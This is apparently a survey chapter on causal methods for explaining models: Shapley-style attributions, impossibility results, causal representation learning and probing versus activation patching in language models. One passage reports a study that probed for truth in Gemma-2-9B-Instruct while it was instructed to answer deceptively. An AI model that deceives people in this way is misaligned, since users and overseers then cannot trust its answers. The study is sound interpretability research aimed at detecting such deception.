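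Setting carbohydrate instead of just observing it doesn't change what glucose indicates, because nothing in this graph affects carbohydrate. Knowing about breakfast therefore still helps the doctor interpret the test, and the method counts this towards the importance of glucose. For the patient who ate 40 grams, glucose gets about 37 points under both methods. Ordinary Shapley values also give carbohydrate 34 points, which accounts for the rest of the rise from 15% to 87%. The cc-Shapley scores add up to 37, so they don't divide a prediction among the features as Shapley values normally do.

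They also describe diabetes rather than a model, because Y in the formula is the patient's actual condition. A model that predicts diabetes as well as possible from these two features must use carbohydrate, since the model's log odds are roughly 0.4G − 0.16C − 43.7. Under the marginal rule, a breakfast with 80 grams of carbohydrate contributes −0.16 × (80 − 60) = −3.2 to the log odds. That number correctly describes the model, which subtracts the effect of breakfast from the glucose reading. An engineer who saw a score of zero would wrongly conclude that the model ignores breakfast. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues also explain a model's output, so they too give large breakfasts a negative score here, as Martin and Haufe found.

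The interventional standard therefore gives different numbers when applied to the model than when applied to the world. To apply it to the world, analysts must know the causal graph and assume that it omits no common causes. Martin and Haufe met these conditions in their main examples by simulating the data, and for a real dataset of protein measurements they used a published graph. They also tested 3,000 simulated linear systems, estimating the graph from the data with an algorithm that relies on the noise not being normally distributed.

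An analyst without a graph could avoid collider bias by scoring each feature on its own, but this would miss any information that features carry only in combination. In the XOR example, neither input predicts the output by itself, although together they determine it.

### Limits on what attributions can reveal

Even after an analyst chooses a rule for missing features, the resulting scores may not show how the model would respond to a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values under the marginal rule are complete and linear,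 as is Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a small increase in an applicant's income would raise or lower the predicted risk of default, and she decides by applying some rule to the attribution score for income. The theorem limits how reliable her rule can be in the worst case, over all the models she might be facing. If the rule guarantees a probability p of recognising a model whose output rises, the most it can guarantee for a model whose output falls is 1 − p. She could get equally good guarantees by ignoring the score and guessing at random.

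The proof assumes that income can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the comparison data include some incomes outside the range she is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour she is asking about within that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for questions such as whether the output rises or falls.

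The theorem is easiest to see in a model with a single feature, where completeness requires the score to equal f(x) minus the average output. If the model is linear, the analyst can find its coefficient by dividing the score by the difference between the applicant's income and the mean, unless the income is exactly average. This doesn't work for flexible models. Changing a flexible model's outputs far from the applicant can shift the average to any value without affecting its behaviour nearby, so any local behaviour can occur with any score.

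A worst-case result leaves open whether attributions are useful for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, with ten neural networks trained on each. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. Simpler methods, such as the model's slope at the input, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. For a small enough change in a feature, the slope must give the right answer, because it measures how the output responds to such a change.

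The theorem applies to the marginal rule, which is the usual form of interventional attribution. It doesn't directly apply to the conditional and causal rules when features are correlated, because those rules aren't linear in the required sense. In the chain example, the model 2X2 doesn't use X1, but the causal rule gives X1 a score of 1. The theorem's limited scope is no reason to trust the conditional and causal rules more for the questions it covers. When the features are independent and none affects another, both rules coincide with the marginal rule, so the theorem applies to them.

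Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature, rerunning the model and recording the result, as many times as the question requires. This is also an intervention on the model's input, so the theorem counts against summarising many interventions in one score per feature, but not against the interventional standard.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a separate result about ranking features by overall importance when the same kind of model is trained repeatedly on data with correlated features. They call a ranking faithful if it agrees with the scores from each model, stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. No ranking can have all three properties if, for any two features in a correlated group, some training run scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The proof,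 which they also checked by computer, is only a few lines long. If two models order a pair of features differently, a complete ranking that is the same for both must disagree with one of them.

The argument depends mostly on that assumption. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds when the features play symmetric roles in the data and the training procedure does not inherently favor any of them. They also found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. In lending, for example, income and debt-to-income ratio are often correlated. A lender that has to explain rejections to applicants might give a different main reason after retraining its model with a new random seed.

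This limit applies to interventional attribution too, but it isn't necessarily a fault. Two training runs can produce models that rely on different features, and the marginal rule is right to score the features differently for each model. A lender explaining the one model it used can give up stability and still have a faithful, complete ranking, but someone making a claim about the data, or about models of that kind in general, needs stability. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over about 25 trained models and reporting a tie when the data don't favour either feature.

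Caraker and colleagues also prove that switching to the conditional rule does not solve the problem when the correlated features have equal effects on the outcome and symmetric positions in the causal graph. This result doesn't cover a pair in which one feature causes the other. A root-cause ordering might produce a stable ranking for such a pair, but the stability would come partly from the analyst's choice of graph.

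## Recovering latent causal variables from data

The attribution methods described so far score the columns of a dataset, such as income or age, and it makes sense to talk about changing one of these. Images and text don't come with such columns. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses small computer-drawn pictures of two balls in a box. Each picture consists of 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each), but the two coordinates of each ball determine all of them. Moving a ball changes many pixels at once, whereas overwriting one pixel only puts a speck on the picture. The first ball's position also influences the second's, and arrows between pixels can't express this, because no pixel in a drawn picture causes another. Similarly, moving a story from the past tense to the present changes many tokens together, and changing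 just one usually produces a sentence nobody would write.

Causal representation learning aims to find the variables behind such data. Much of the earlier work looked for latent variables that are statistically independent of one another. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) object that people often reason with variables that aren't independent, such as whether a picture contains a sink and whether it contains a mirror. They look instead for variables that somebody could intervene on separately.

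In the usual setup, latent variables Z = (Z1, …, Zd) follow a structural causal model with an unknown graph, and an unknown mixing function g turns them into the observations, X = g(Z). The goal is to recover Z and the graph from data on X. The mixing function has to be injective, so that different latent values never produce the same observation. Even then, the data can't determine how the latents are numbered or what units they have, so Z can be recovered at best up to relabelling and rescaling.

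These two ambiguities are not a problem for interventional attribution. A latent's score depends on how the output changes when the latent is set to its actual value, and that change is the same whether the latent is a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ambiguities that mix one latent with another are more serious.

### Why observation is not enough

Suppose two lamps shine on two sensors, and the brightness of each lamp varies independently around its average. Let Z1 and Z2 be the deviations from the averages, both normally distributed, in units that give each a variance of 1. The sensor readings, also measured from their averages, are

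X1 = 2Z1 + Z2 and X2 = Z1 + Z2

A researcher with only the readings can work out that their variances are 5 and 2 and their covariance is 3. These values fully determine a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so the researcher could learn nothing else even from unlimited data.

Now define A = (Z1 + Z2)/√2 and B = (Z2 − Z1)/√2, which amounts to rotating the latent axes by 45°. A and B are also independent and normal with a variance of 1. In terms of them, the readings are

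X1 = (3A − B)/√2 and X2 = √2·A

The variances and covariance are still 5, 2 and 3. With the lamps as latents, both sensors respond to both variables, but with A and B as latents, the second sensor responds to only one. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, as do those given by other angles. In matrix form, X = GZ has covariance GGᵀ, which stays the same under any rotation of the latents. Song described this ambiguity for a language model's activations.

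With nonlinear mixing, the range of alternatives is even larger. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that this is true even when the latents don't affect one another, which ought to be the easiest case.

### What an intervention adds

Suppose somebody now connects the first lamp to a less steady power supply, which raises the variance of Z1 from 1 to 4 and changes nothing else. The latent covariance goes from the identity matrix to diag(4, 1). The researcher has readings from both environments and can estimate two covariance matrices (a semicolon separates the rows):

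Σ₀ = GGᵀ = [5 3; 3 2]

Σ₁ = G diag(4, 1) Gᵀ = [17 9; 9 5]

Multiplying the second by the inverse of the first gives

Σ₁Σ₀⁻¹ = G diag(4, 1) G⁻¹ = [7 −6; 3 −2]

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of G, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which the latents' variances changed. The eigenvalue 4 has the eigenvector (2, 1), which is the first lamp's effect on the two sensors. The eigenvalue 1 has the eigenvector (1, 1), the second lamp's effect. An eigenvector has no fixed length, so the scale of each latent remains unknown.

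The rotated variables, A and B, no longer fit as well in the new environment. Each has a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is −1.5, so a model that uses them can only describe the new power supply as a coordinated change to both. If the variances of both lamps had risen by the same factor, the two eigenvalues would be equal and every rotation would fit again.

The calculation also assumes that the lamps don't affect each other. Squires and colleagues use a two-variable example to show that one change of variance can't establish this. In terms of the lamps, suppose the first lamp partly drives the second, so that the second lamp's brightness is W = Z1 + Z2, where Z2 is now random noise in that lamp. Sensor readings of X1 = Z1 + W and X2 = W are then the same as before in both environments. To find out whether one lamp drives the other, the researcher also needs an intervention on the second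 lamp.

A soft intervention changes how a latent depends on its causes but may leave some dependence in place, as when somebody weakens the connection so that W = ½Z1 + noise. A hard, or perfect, intervention removes the dependence, as when somebody disconnects the second lamp from the first and drives it with its own random signal. The do-operator describes a special case of this, which sets the latent to a fixed value. A single-node intervention changes one latent's mechanism in a given environment, while a multi-node intervention changes several. The researcher usually doesn't know which latents an intervention has changed, and doesn't see the same case with and without it.

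A hard intervention on the second lamp shows whether the first lamp drives it. For normally distributed latents, the log density is a constant minus half a sum of squares, one for each latent. Each square measures how far the latent is from the value its causes predict, relative to its noise. Intervening on a latent replaces its square with a new one. If the lamps are independent, the old and new squares are both multiples of Z2², so they differ only in size. If the first lamp drives the second, and W is the second lamp's value, the old square is (W − Z1)² and the new one is a multiple of W². The difference in log density between the environments then involves two directions instead of one.

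The researcher can count these directions without knowing the latents, because the number of directions is the rank of the difference between the two precision matrices (the inverses of the covariance matrices of X). Squires and colleagues use this rank in an algorithm that first finds the latents without causes, for which the rank is 1, and then works down the graph.

### The main identifiability theorems

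Squires and colleagues prove that, when both the mixing and the latent model are linear, observational data plus one perfect intervention on each latent are enough to recover the latents and their graph. They also prove that single-node interventions must cover every latent in the worst case, because if even one is missed, two different models can fit all the data.

The same idea carries over to nonlinear mixing, because the mixing function is the same in every environment. A change of variables from z to x multiplies the density by a factor that depends only on g, and this factor cancels when we compare two environments:

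log pᵢ(x) − log p₀(x) = log pᵢ(z) − log p₀(z), where x = g(z)

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu et al., 2026) shows that several identifiability proofs, developed separately, all use log ratios like this one. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran et al., 2023) uses the ratio for latents that follow a linear model with normally distributed noise. The right-hand side is then a quadratic function of the latents with the structure described above. The paper proves that this determines the mixing function up to a linear map, after which the linear theory applies.

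The ratio also gives a training method, because a classifier trained to tell intervened samples from ordinary ones estimates the left-hand side. Buchholz and colleagues train a neural network this way, with a last layer that has the quadratic form the theory predicts. In their simulations with five or ten latents, the recovered latents had an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 with the true ones. However, these interventions changed both the mean and the variance of the target latent. The theory doesn't require the mean to shift, but when it didn't, training often failed to find the best solution.

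Ahuja and colleagues instead make no assumptions about the latents' graph and very few about their distribution. They assume the mixing function is a polynomial and train an encoder and a polynomial decoder to reconstruct the observations. They prove that if reconstruction is exact, every learned coordinate is a weighted sum of the true latents plus a constant. For example, with a single latent z and a quadratic mixing function, a learned coordinate that was quadratic in z would have a square of degree four, but the true mixing function produces terms only up to degree two.

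They then use data in which somebody has fixed the latent z_i at a constant, and they require one learned coordinate to be constant on those data. This coordinate has the form

ẑ = e·z_i + a·z_rest + b

The other latents still vary in every direction, so ẑ can only be constant if the weights a are all zero. This leaves only z_i, up to scale and shift. The argument depends on do-interventions, but Buchholz and colleagues have to exclude them, and they show that their result would otherwise fail. "One hard intervention per latent" is therefore a different condition in different theorems, and an experimenter could not satisfy all of them with one set of interventions.

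*Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) combines linear mixing with a nonlinear latent model. It uses the score, the gradient of the log density. When an intervention changes one latent's mechanism, the score changes only in the coordinates of that latent and its direct causes. An incorrect unmixing spreads the change over more coordinates, so the method looks for the unmixing under which the fewest coordinates change.

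Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) do not restrict the mixing or the latent model to a particular family of functions. Ng and colleagues explain that this generality requires the interventions to be hard and the researcher to know which environments share a target. They prove that, for single-node interventions, knowing which environments share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, up to relabelling.

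| Result | Mixing function | Latent model | Hard interventions needed | What they recover | What soft interventions recover instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One per latent | Latents up to order and scale; graph | Which latents are ancestors of which |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Almost unrestricted | One do-intervention per latent | Latents up to order, scale and shift | Blocks of latents, if the target's range no longer depends on its ancestors |
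| Buchholz and colleagues | Any smooth injective function | Linear with normal noise | One per latent, not fixing its value | Latents up to order and scale; graph | Which latents are ancestors of which |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | General | General | Several environments, with known sharing of targets | Latents up to order and a separate invertible function of each; graph | Not covered |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Sufficiently nonlinear | One per latent | Latents up to order and scale; graph | Graph, with some latents still mixed |

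### What soft interventions leave ambiguous

Soft interventions are often the only ones available. Ng and colleagues give the example of RNA interference, which changes how a gene behaves without cutting it off from its regulators. In a linear model, such interventions reveal that one latent is an ancestor of another, but not whether it is a direct cause. If Z1 affects Z2 and Z2 affects Z3, a researcher can't tell whether Z1 also affects Z3 directly. Buchholz and colleagues add that if every intervention changes only a latent's noise, and not how the latent depends on its causes, any causal graph is compatible with the data.

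Soft interventions also leave the latents partly mixed. In the lamp example, suppose the first lamp, Z1, drives the second, W, and let V = W + Z1. Weakening the connection between the lamps also weakens V's dependence on Z1, so it is a soft intervention on V as much as on W, and the data can't show which is the real latent. A hard intervention on W can distinguish them because it makes W independent of Z1. V still depends on Z1, so it can't be the latent that the intervention cut off from its causes.

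This ambiguity affects attribution. Suppose a model's output is W, the brightness of the second lamp. With Z1 and W as the latents, the interventional attribution of Z1 is zero. With Z1 and V as the latents, the output is V − Z1, so Z1 gets an attribution of −1 when it is one unit above its average. Soft interventions alone would give no reason to prefer either number. Even with the right variables, setting one of them may not have a single meaning.

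Nonlinear latent models reduce the ambiguity. Varici and colleagues recover the whole graph from soft interventions, because the nonlinearity rules out many of the alternatives that a linear model would allow. Ng and colleagues extend this to general smooth mixing functions. Their interventions may be soft or hard, affect several latents at once and have unknown targets. They assume each latent is a nonlinear function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and also cover the case where the size of the noise varies.

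Their proof starts by finding a latent that has no effects on other latents. The log density is quadratic in such a latent, so its curvature in that direction is constant and the third derivatives that measure changes in the curvature are zero. These zero derivatives identify the latent at the end of the causal order. Second derivatives can only show which latents are directly related, because they are the same whichever way an arrow points. The proof then removes the last latent and repeats the argument for the rest.

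The recovered graph is complete, but a latent can still be mixed with direct causes that also directly affect everything it affects. In the lamp example, the second lamp affects no other latent, so this condition holds trivially and W still can't be separated from Z1. The method also requires many environments that differ in sufficiently varied ways. One of its two conditions requires at least 10 environments for three latents that are all directly related and 66 for ten such latents, and the other requires more.

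### Fewer environments and finite samples

Intervening on each latent separately becomes expensive when there are hundreds of them. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that, with linear mixing, the number of environments can grow with the logarithm of the number of latents if each intervention targets several latents at once. The researcher doesn't need to know which latents are targeted, but for any two latents, one environment must include an intervention on the first and not the second, and another must do the reverse.

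If each of six latents is switched off in a different pair of four environments, the latent that is off in environments 1 and 2 is the only one active in both 3 and 4. In each environment, the observations vary only along the directions of the active latents, so the variation shared by environments 3 and 4 isolates that latent's column of the mixing matrix. Other pairs of environments isolate the other columns. By the same reasoning, ten environments could separate up to 252 latents, the number of ways to choose five environments out of ten.

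To find the latent graph, Lee and colleagues compare two versions of the environment without interventions that differ in the variances of the latents' noise. This step is an eigenvector calculation much like the one for the lamps, and for the same reason it requires each latent's noise variance to change by a different factor.

The theorems in the table assume, in effect, an unlimited amount of data. Lee and colleagues also bound the error from n samples. For p observed variables and at most r active latents in any environment with interventions, the error in the mixing matrix, divided by √d, is at most a constant times

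√(r · log(pn) / n)

Four times as much data roughly halves the error bound. Recovering the exact graph also requires the weakest arrow to have a strength of at least some constant times √(d² · log(pn) / n). For a given strength, doubling the number of latents requires about four times as many samples. Lee and colleagues know of only one earlier error bound for the same kind of mixing, which required single-node interventions and shrank in proportion to n^(−¼).

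These guarantees rely on two strong assumptions. First, an intervention must fix a latent at a constant, removing both its dependence on its causes and its noise. Second, the observations must be exact linear combinations of the latents. If every sensor had some independent noise, the observations would vary in every direction in every environment, and the intersections that identify the latents would no longer exist in exact form. Both assumptions would be hard to meet in gene-editing experiments that perturb several genes at once, which Lee and colleagues suggest are a good fit for their design.

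An earlier experiment by Squires and colleagues suggests how much data a biological application might need. They took gene activity measurements from 90,000 lung cancer cells with different mutations of one gene and treated each mutation as an intervention. Nobody knows the true latents in these cells, so the team fitted a model to part of the data and tested whether their method could recover that model from simulated samples. It could, but the effects were weaker than in their earlier simulations, so they used 1 million to 100 million simulated samples.

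### Discrete latents without interventions

The rotation problem depends on the latents being continuous. If two latents can each be only 0 or 1, their possible combinations are the corners of a square, and rotating the square by 45° gives values that aren't 0 or 1. But other substitutions are still possible, such as replacing Z2 with a variable that is 1 exactly when Z1 and Z2 differ. Z1 and the new variable together carry the same information as Z1 and Z2.

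Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, rule out such substitutions by assuming that each observation depends on only a few latents. In a school test, for example, the latents might be whether a student has mastered each skill, and most questions would need only one or two. A question that depends only on Z2 would depend on both variables after the substitution, making the pattern of dependence less sparse. Under conditions of this kind, Zhang and colleagues prove that observational data determine the latents up to relabelling, except for a negligible set of parameter values. The observations can be continuous, binary or counts, and their relationship to the latents can be strongly nonlinear.

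Zhang and colleagues argue that discrete latents are also easier to interpret. When skill is modeled as a discrete latent, the data identify the two states, mastery and non-mastery, whereas a cutoff between them on a continuous latent has no fixed meaning because the data don't determine the scale.

Recovering the latents still doesn't reveal the direction of every arrow. Any joint distribution of two binary variables could arise with either one causing the other. The estimation method of Zhang and colleagues therefore recovers the latent graph only up to its Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) shows why the missing directions can matter, using a linear model of three variables with normal noise. The graphs X → Y → W and X ← Y → W fit the same observational data, but changing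 X affects W only in the first.

### A test on a physical system

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on data simulated to satisfy the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. Five inputs control the images: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The experimenters set these inputs, so they knew the true latents. They also checked that a neural network trained on the true input values could recover all five from the images, which shows that the images contain the necessary information.

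Gamella and colleagues first tested the classifier-based method of Buchholz and colleagues on 60,000 camera images, with one environment for each latent and one without interventions. They drew the five inputs from a linear model with normal noise, as the theory requires. The recovered latents had an average correlation of only 0.285 with the true ones, and five training runs produced five very different graphs. With simulated images generated from the same inputs, the correlation rose to 0.891.

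The main difference is that the simulator always produces the same image from the same inputs, while the tunnel does not. The light source flickers about 2,000 times a second, and the camera also adds noise. Buchholz and colleagues say that their theory extends to noise added to the observations, but in the tunnel the strength of the noise depends on the angles of the filters. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing. This explanation is plausible, and adding realistic noise to the simulator would test it directly.

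Noise doesn't explain the other two failures, since both methods did about as badly on simulated images as on real ones. The second method looks for the latents that different kinds of measurement have in common. It recovered the colours from the images and the light sensors, even though different light settings can produce similar sensor readings, which violates the assumption of injective mixing. It failed to recover the filter angles from the images and the angle sensors. The angle sensors report those angles almost perfectly, but the part of the network that processes images had not learned to extract them. The third method, CITRIS, uses sequences of images along with a record of which latent was changed at each step. Its learned variables explained on average only 9% of the variance in the latents they were meant to match.

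So only the first failure points clearly to a wrong assumption about the mixing. In the other two, training may have failed to find a solution that exists in theory, or there may have been too little data. Gamella and colleagues searched over many training settings and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but could not rule out these explanations. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also found that training choices matter a lot. On the CausalVerse benchmark, the same kind of causal constraint worked well or badly depending on whether it was combined with reconstructing the input, filling in missing parts or matching different views of the same case.

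The tunnel was in some ways an easy test, since the experimenters could carry out exactly the interventions each method needed. They also chose the causal relationships among the five inputs and imposed them by computer. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether the latents behind real data follow the linear or additive models that the theorems assume, or whether an intervention outside a laboratory would change only the latents it targets.

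## Decoding a concept and testing whether the model uses it

Many researchers who study language models start with a concept they can already name, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and look for it in the activations rather than trying to discover unknown variables. The simplest tool is a probe, here a small classifier that predicts from one layer's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. The estimand is the best accuracy that this kind of classifier, usually linear, could reach on new sentences.

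High accuracy shows that the concept is easy to read at that layer, but it doesn't show that training put it there. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) trained a small network on lists of 32 binary inputs. The network had to report the value of one input and, separately, whether the sum of four others was odd. Before training, a linear probe could already read the first feature from the next-to-last layer with at least 98% accuracy. After training, the network reported both features perfectly, yet the first accounted for much more of the variation in that layer. How strongly a layer represents a feature is therefore a poor guide to the feature's role.

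A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than the concept it is meant to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that detects word frequency, which correlates with them. A probe may also memorise which label goes with each word. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, researchers check for memorisation with control tasks, in which each word gets a random label. A probe that does equally well on random labels is probably memorising.

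Even a probe that passes these checks may read information that later layers ignore. Take the sentence "The boys with the key ___ the door", where the model must choose between "lock" and "locks". Let z be 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and suppose the activation at some layer has two coordinates, h1 and h2, which both equal z. Later layers compute

D = 4h1

where D is the logit of "lock" minus the logit of "locks". (A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.) A probe that reads only h2 is right every time, but nothing that happens to h2 can affect the verb.

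### Four ways to intervene

To find out whether the model uses the concept, the researcher has to intervene on the activation. Four kinds of intervention are common, and each estimates a different quantity. The last two columns show the change in D for the sentence above, where D starts at 4.

| Test | Estimand: the average change in D when the researcher ... | Changing h1 | Changing h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
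| Ablation | sets a component to a fixed or uninformative value (here 0) | −4 | 0 |
| Concept erasure | removes every direction from which a linear probe can read the concept | −4 (erases both) | −4 (erases both) |
| Activation patching | gives a component the value it has on another prompt (here a singular one) | −8 | 0 |
| Steering | adds a multiple of a chosen direction (here −1 times one coordinate) | −4 | 0 |

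Ablation replaces a component's value with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on a randomly chosen prompt. The measured effect can depend on which replacement researchers choose.

Concept erasure targets a concept instead of a component. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes the direction it uses, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no probe does better than chance. If the first probe uses h2, removing h2 leaves D at 4. The second probe then uses h1, and removing h1 reduces D to 0. The test shows that the output depends on something the researcher erased, but it doesn't show which direction was responsible.

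Activation patching takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the base prompt ("The boys with the key ...") and record D, which is 4.
2. Run a source prompt ("The boy with the key ..."), where D is −4, and store the activation at the chosen layer and position.
3. Run the base prompt again, overwrite all or part of the activation there with the stored value, let the later layers finish, and record D.

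A common way to report the result is as a share of the difference between the two prompts:

(D_patched − D_base) / (D_source − D_base)

Patching h1 gives (−4 − 4)/(−4 − 4) = 1, so the output exactly matches that of the source prompt. Patching h2 gives 0. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including a measure such as the logit difference because the effects of most patches roughly add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

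To build a steering vector, researchers often subtract the average activation on singular sentences from the average on plural ones. In the example, this gives the direction (1, 1). Adding or subtracting it changes the verb, although only one of its two components has any effect. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about real models. A steering vector that works lets researchers control the behaviour, but it may mix several concepts and need not match any variable in the model's computation.

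Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with patching in a vision transformer they had trained to count shapes. Such a model divides an image into squares and processes each one as a token, along with a summary token that produces the answer. In the final layers, linear probes could read the count from the tokens of individual shapes with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but patching did change the answer. When Huang and Chang copied one shape's activation from a picture with two shapes into the run for a picture with only that shape, the answer changed from 1 to 2. They tentatively suggest that the summary token is still collecting partial information from the shapes in the middle layers and has finished by the final ones. The patch may also have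 carried over information that a linear probe can't read, since it copied the token's whole activation.

Similar mismatches occur in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. The team split the activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

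The first figure is not very surprising, because the team chose those features partly for their effect on the answer. The low figure for the probe's own features is more informative. But when the team ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%.

### Did the intervention change the concept and nothing else?

An intervention on "number" is hard to interpret if it changes only part of what the activation encodes about number, or if it changes other things too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring these problems through completeness, the degree to which an intervention changes the target concept as intended, and selectivity, the degree to which it leaves other concepts unchanged.

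They tested BERT, an older language model that fills gaps in sentences, on Wikipedia sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The interventions targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and were meant to leave alone the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"), which doesn't affect the correct verb. They used 40% of the sentences to train the probes that guided the interventions, 40% to train separate validation probes, and 20% for testing. In the validation probes' training data, the subject's number was independent of the other noun's, so a probe for one couldn't rely on the other.

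Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's prediction after the intervention and the intended prediction. The distance is total variation, which for two options is the difference between the probabilities they give to either option. If the aim is to turn singular into plural and the probe gives plural a probability of 90%, completeness is 0.9. If the aim is to erase number, the intended prediction is 50% for each value, and the team rescales the distance so that a fully confident prediction has a completeness of 0.

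Selectivity is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's predictions for the other noun before and after the intervention, taken as a fraction of the largest possible distance. If the prediction moves from 80% plural to 60%, the distance is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, and selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing scores badly despite perfect selectivity.

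These are the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Method | How it intervenes | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation across linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Same, with a stronger search | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
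| PGD | Same, in repeated small steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erases directions one after another | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases a small subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable in every layer. The three gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

Erasure did badly. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that, after erasure, the validation probe still assigned an average probability of about 83% to one of the two values. AlterRep used the same classifiers and reached 1.00. Canby and colleagues suggest that the aim of erasure is itself the problem, because "boy" always has a grammatical number in an English sentence. The validation probes had not been trained on activations like the erased ones, so part of the low score may come from the probes themselves.

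Using a probe to check an intervention is also somewhat circular. In the two-coordinate example, a validation probe that reads only h2 would give a perfect completeness score to an intervention that flips h2, even if the verb didn't change. Canby and colleagues therefore also measured BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb, which was 98.6% without intervention. More reliable interventions generally lowered this accuracy more, and AlterRep brought it almost to zero at most intervention strengths.

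*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measures to newer models. It intervenes without a probe, moving the activation in the direction that most raises the logit of one verb form over the other. On the same kind of sentences, this method had a reliability of 0.87 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, it had 0.89 and AlterRep had 0.49. The method is therefore a good way to control the output, but it's a weaker test of whether the model uses grammatical number, because a direction chosen to change the verb will do so whatever the model normally relies on.

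Accurate probes don't guarantee that any of these interventions will work. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes were almost perfect at every layer of two models that handle both text and images, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL neither one direction nor several produced the selective effect the researchers sought.

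### Sufficient, necessary and unique

Suppose two components, A and B, each detect a plural subject, and the model writes a plural verb if either of them does. A researcher runs the model on a sentence with a singular subject and patches in A's activation from a plural one. The verb becomes plural, so A is sufficient. She then runs the model on a plural sentence and patches in A's activation from a singular one. The verb stays plural because B is still active, so A isn't necessary. A also isn't unique, because patching in B's activation would have made the first verb plural too.

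If the model needed both components to write a plural verb, the results would be reversed. Patching A into the singular run would do nothing, and replacing it in the plural run would break the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls the two directions denoising and noising, and warns that they are not symmetric. Papers that report only denoising often call the component "the mechanism".

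Noising tests necessity only on the prompts and replacement values a researcher tries. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) makes this limit explicit. It calls features sufficient if activating them improves a model's reasoning in one language, and necessary if suppressing them harms its reasoning in another, but notes that it doesn't mean either term in the logical sense.

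Backup components complicate ablation even more. McGrath and colleagues saw compensation after disabling a whole attention layer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that it also occurs for individual attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. The effect appeared across model sizes and families, and many heads in later layers had only part of their contribution restored after ablation.

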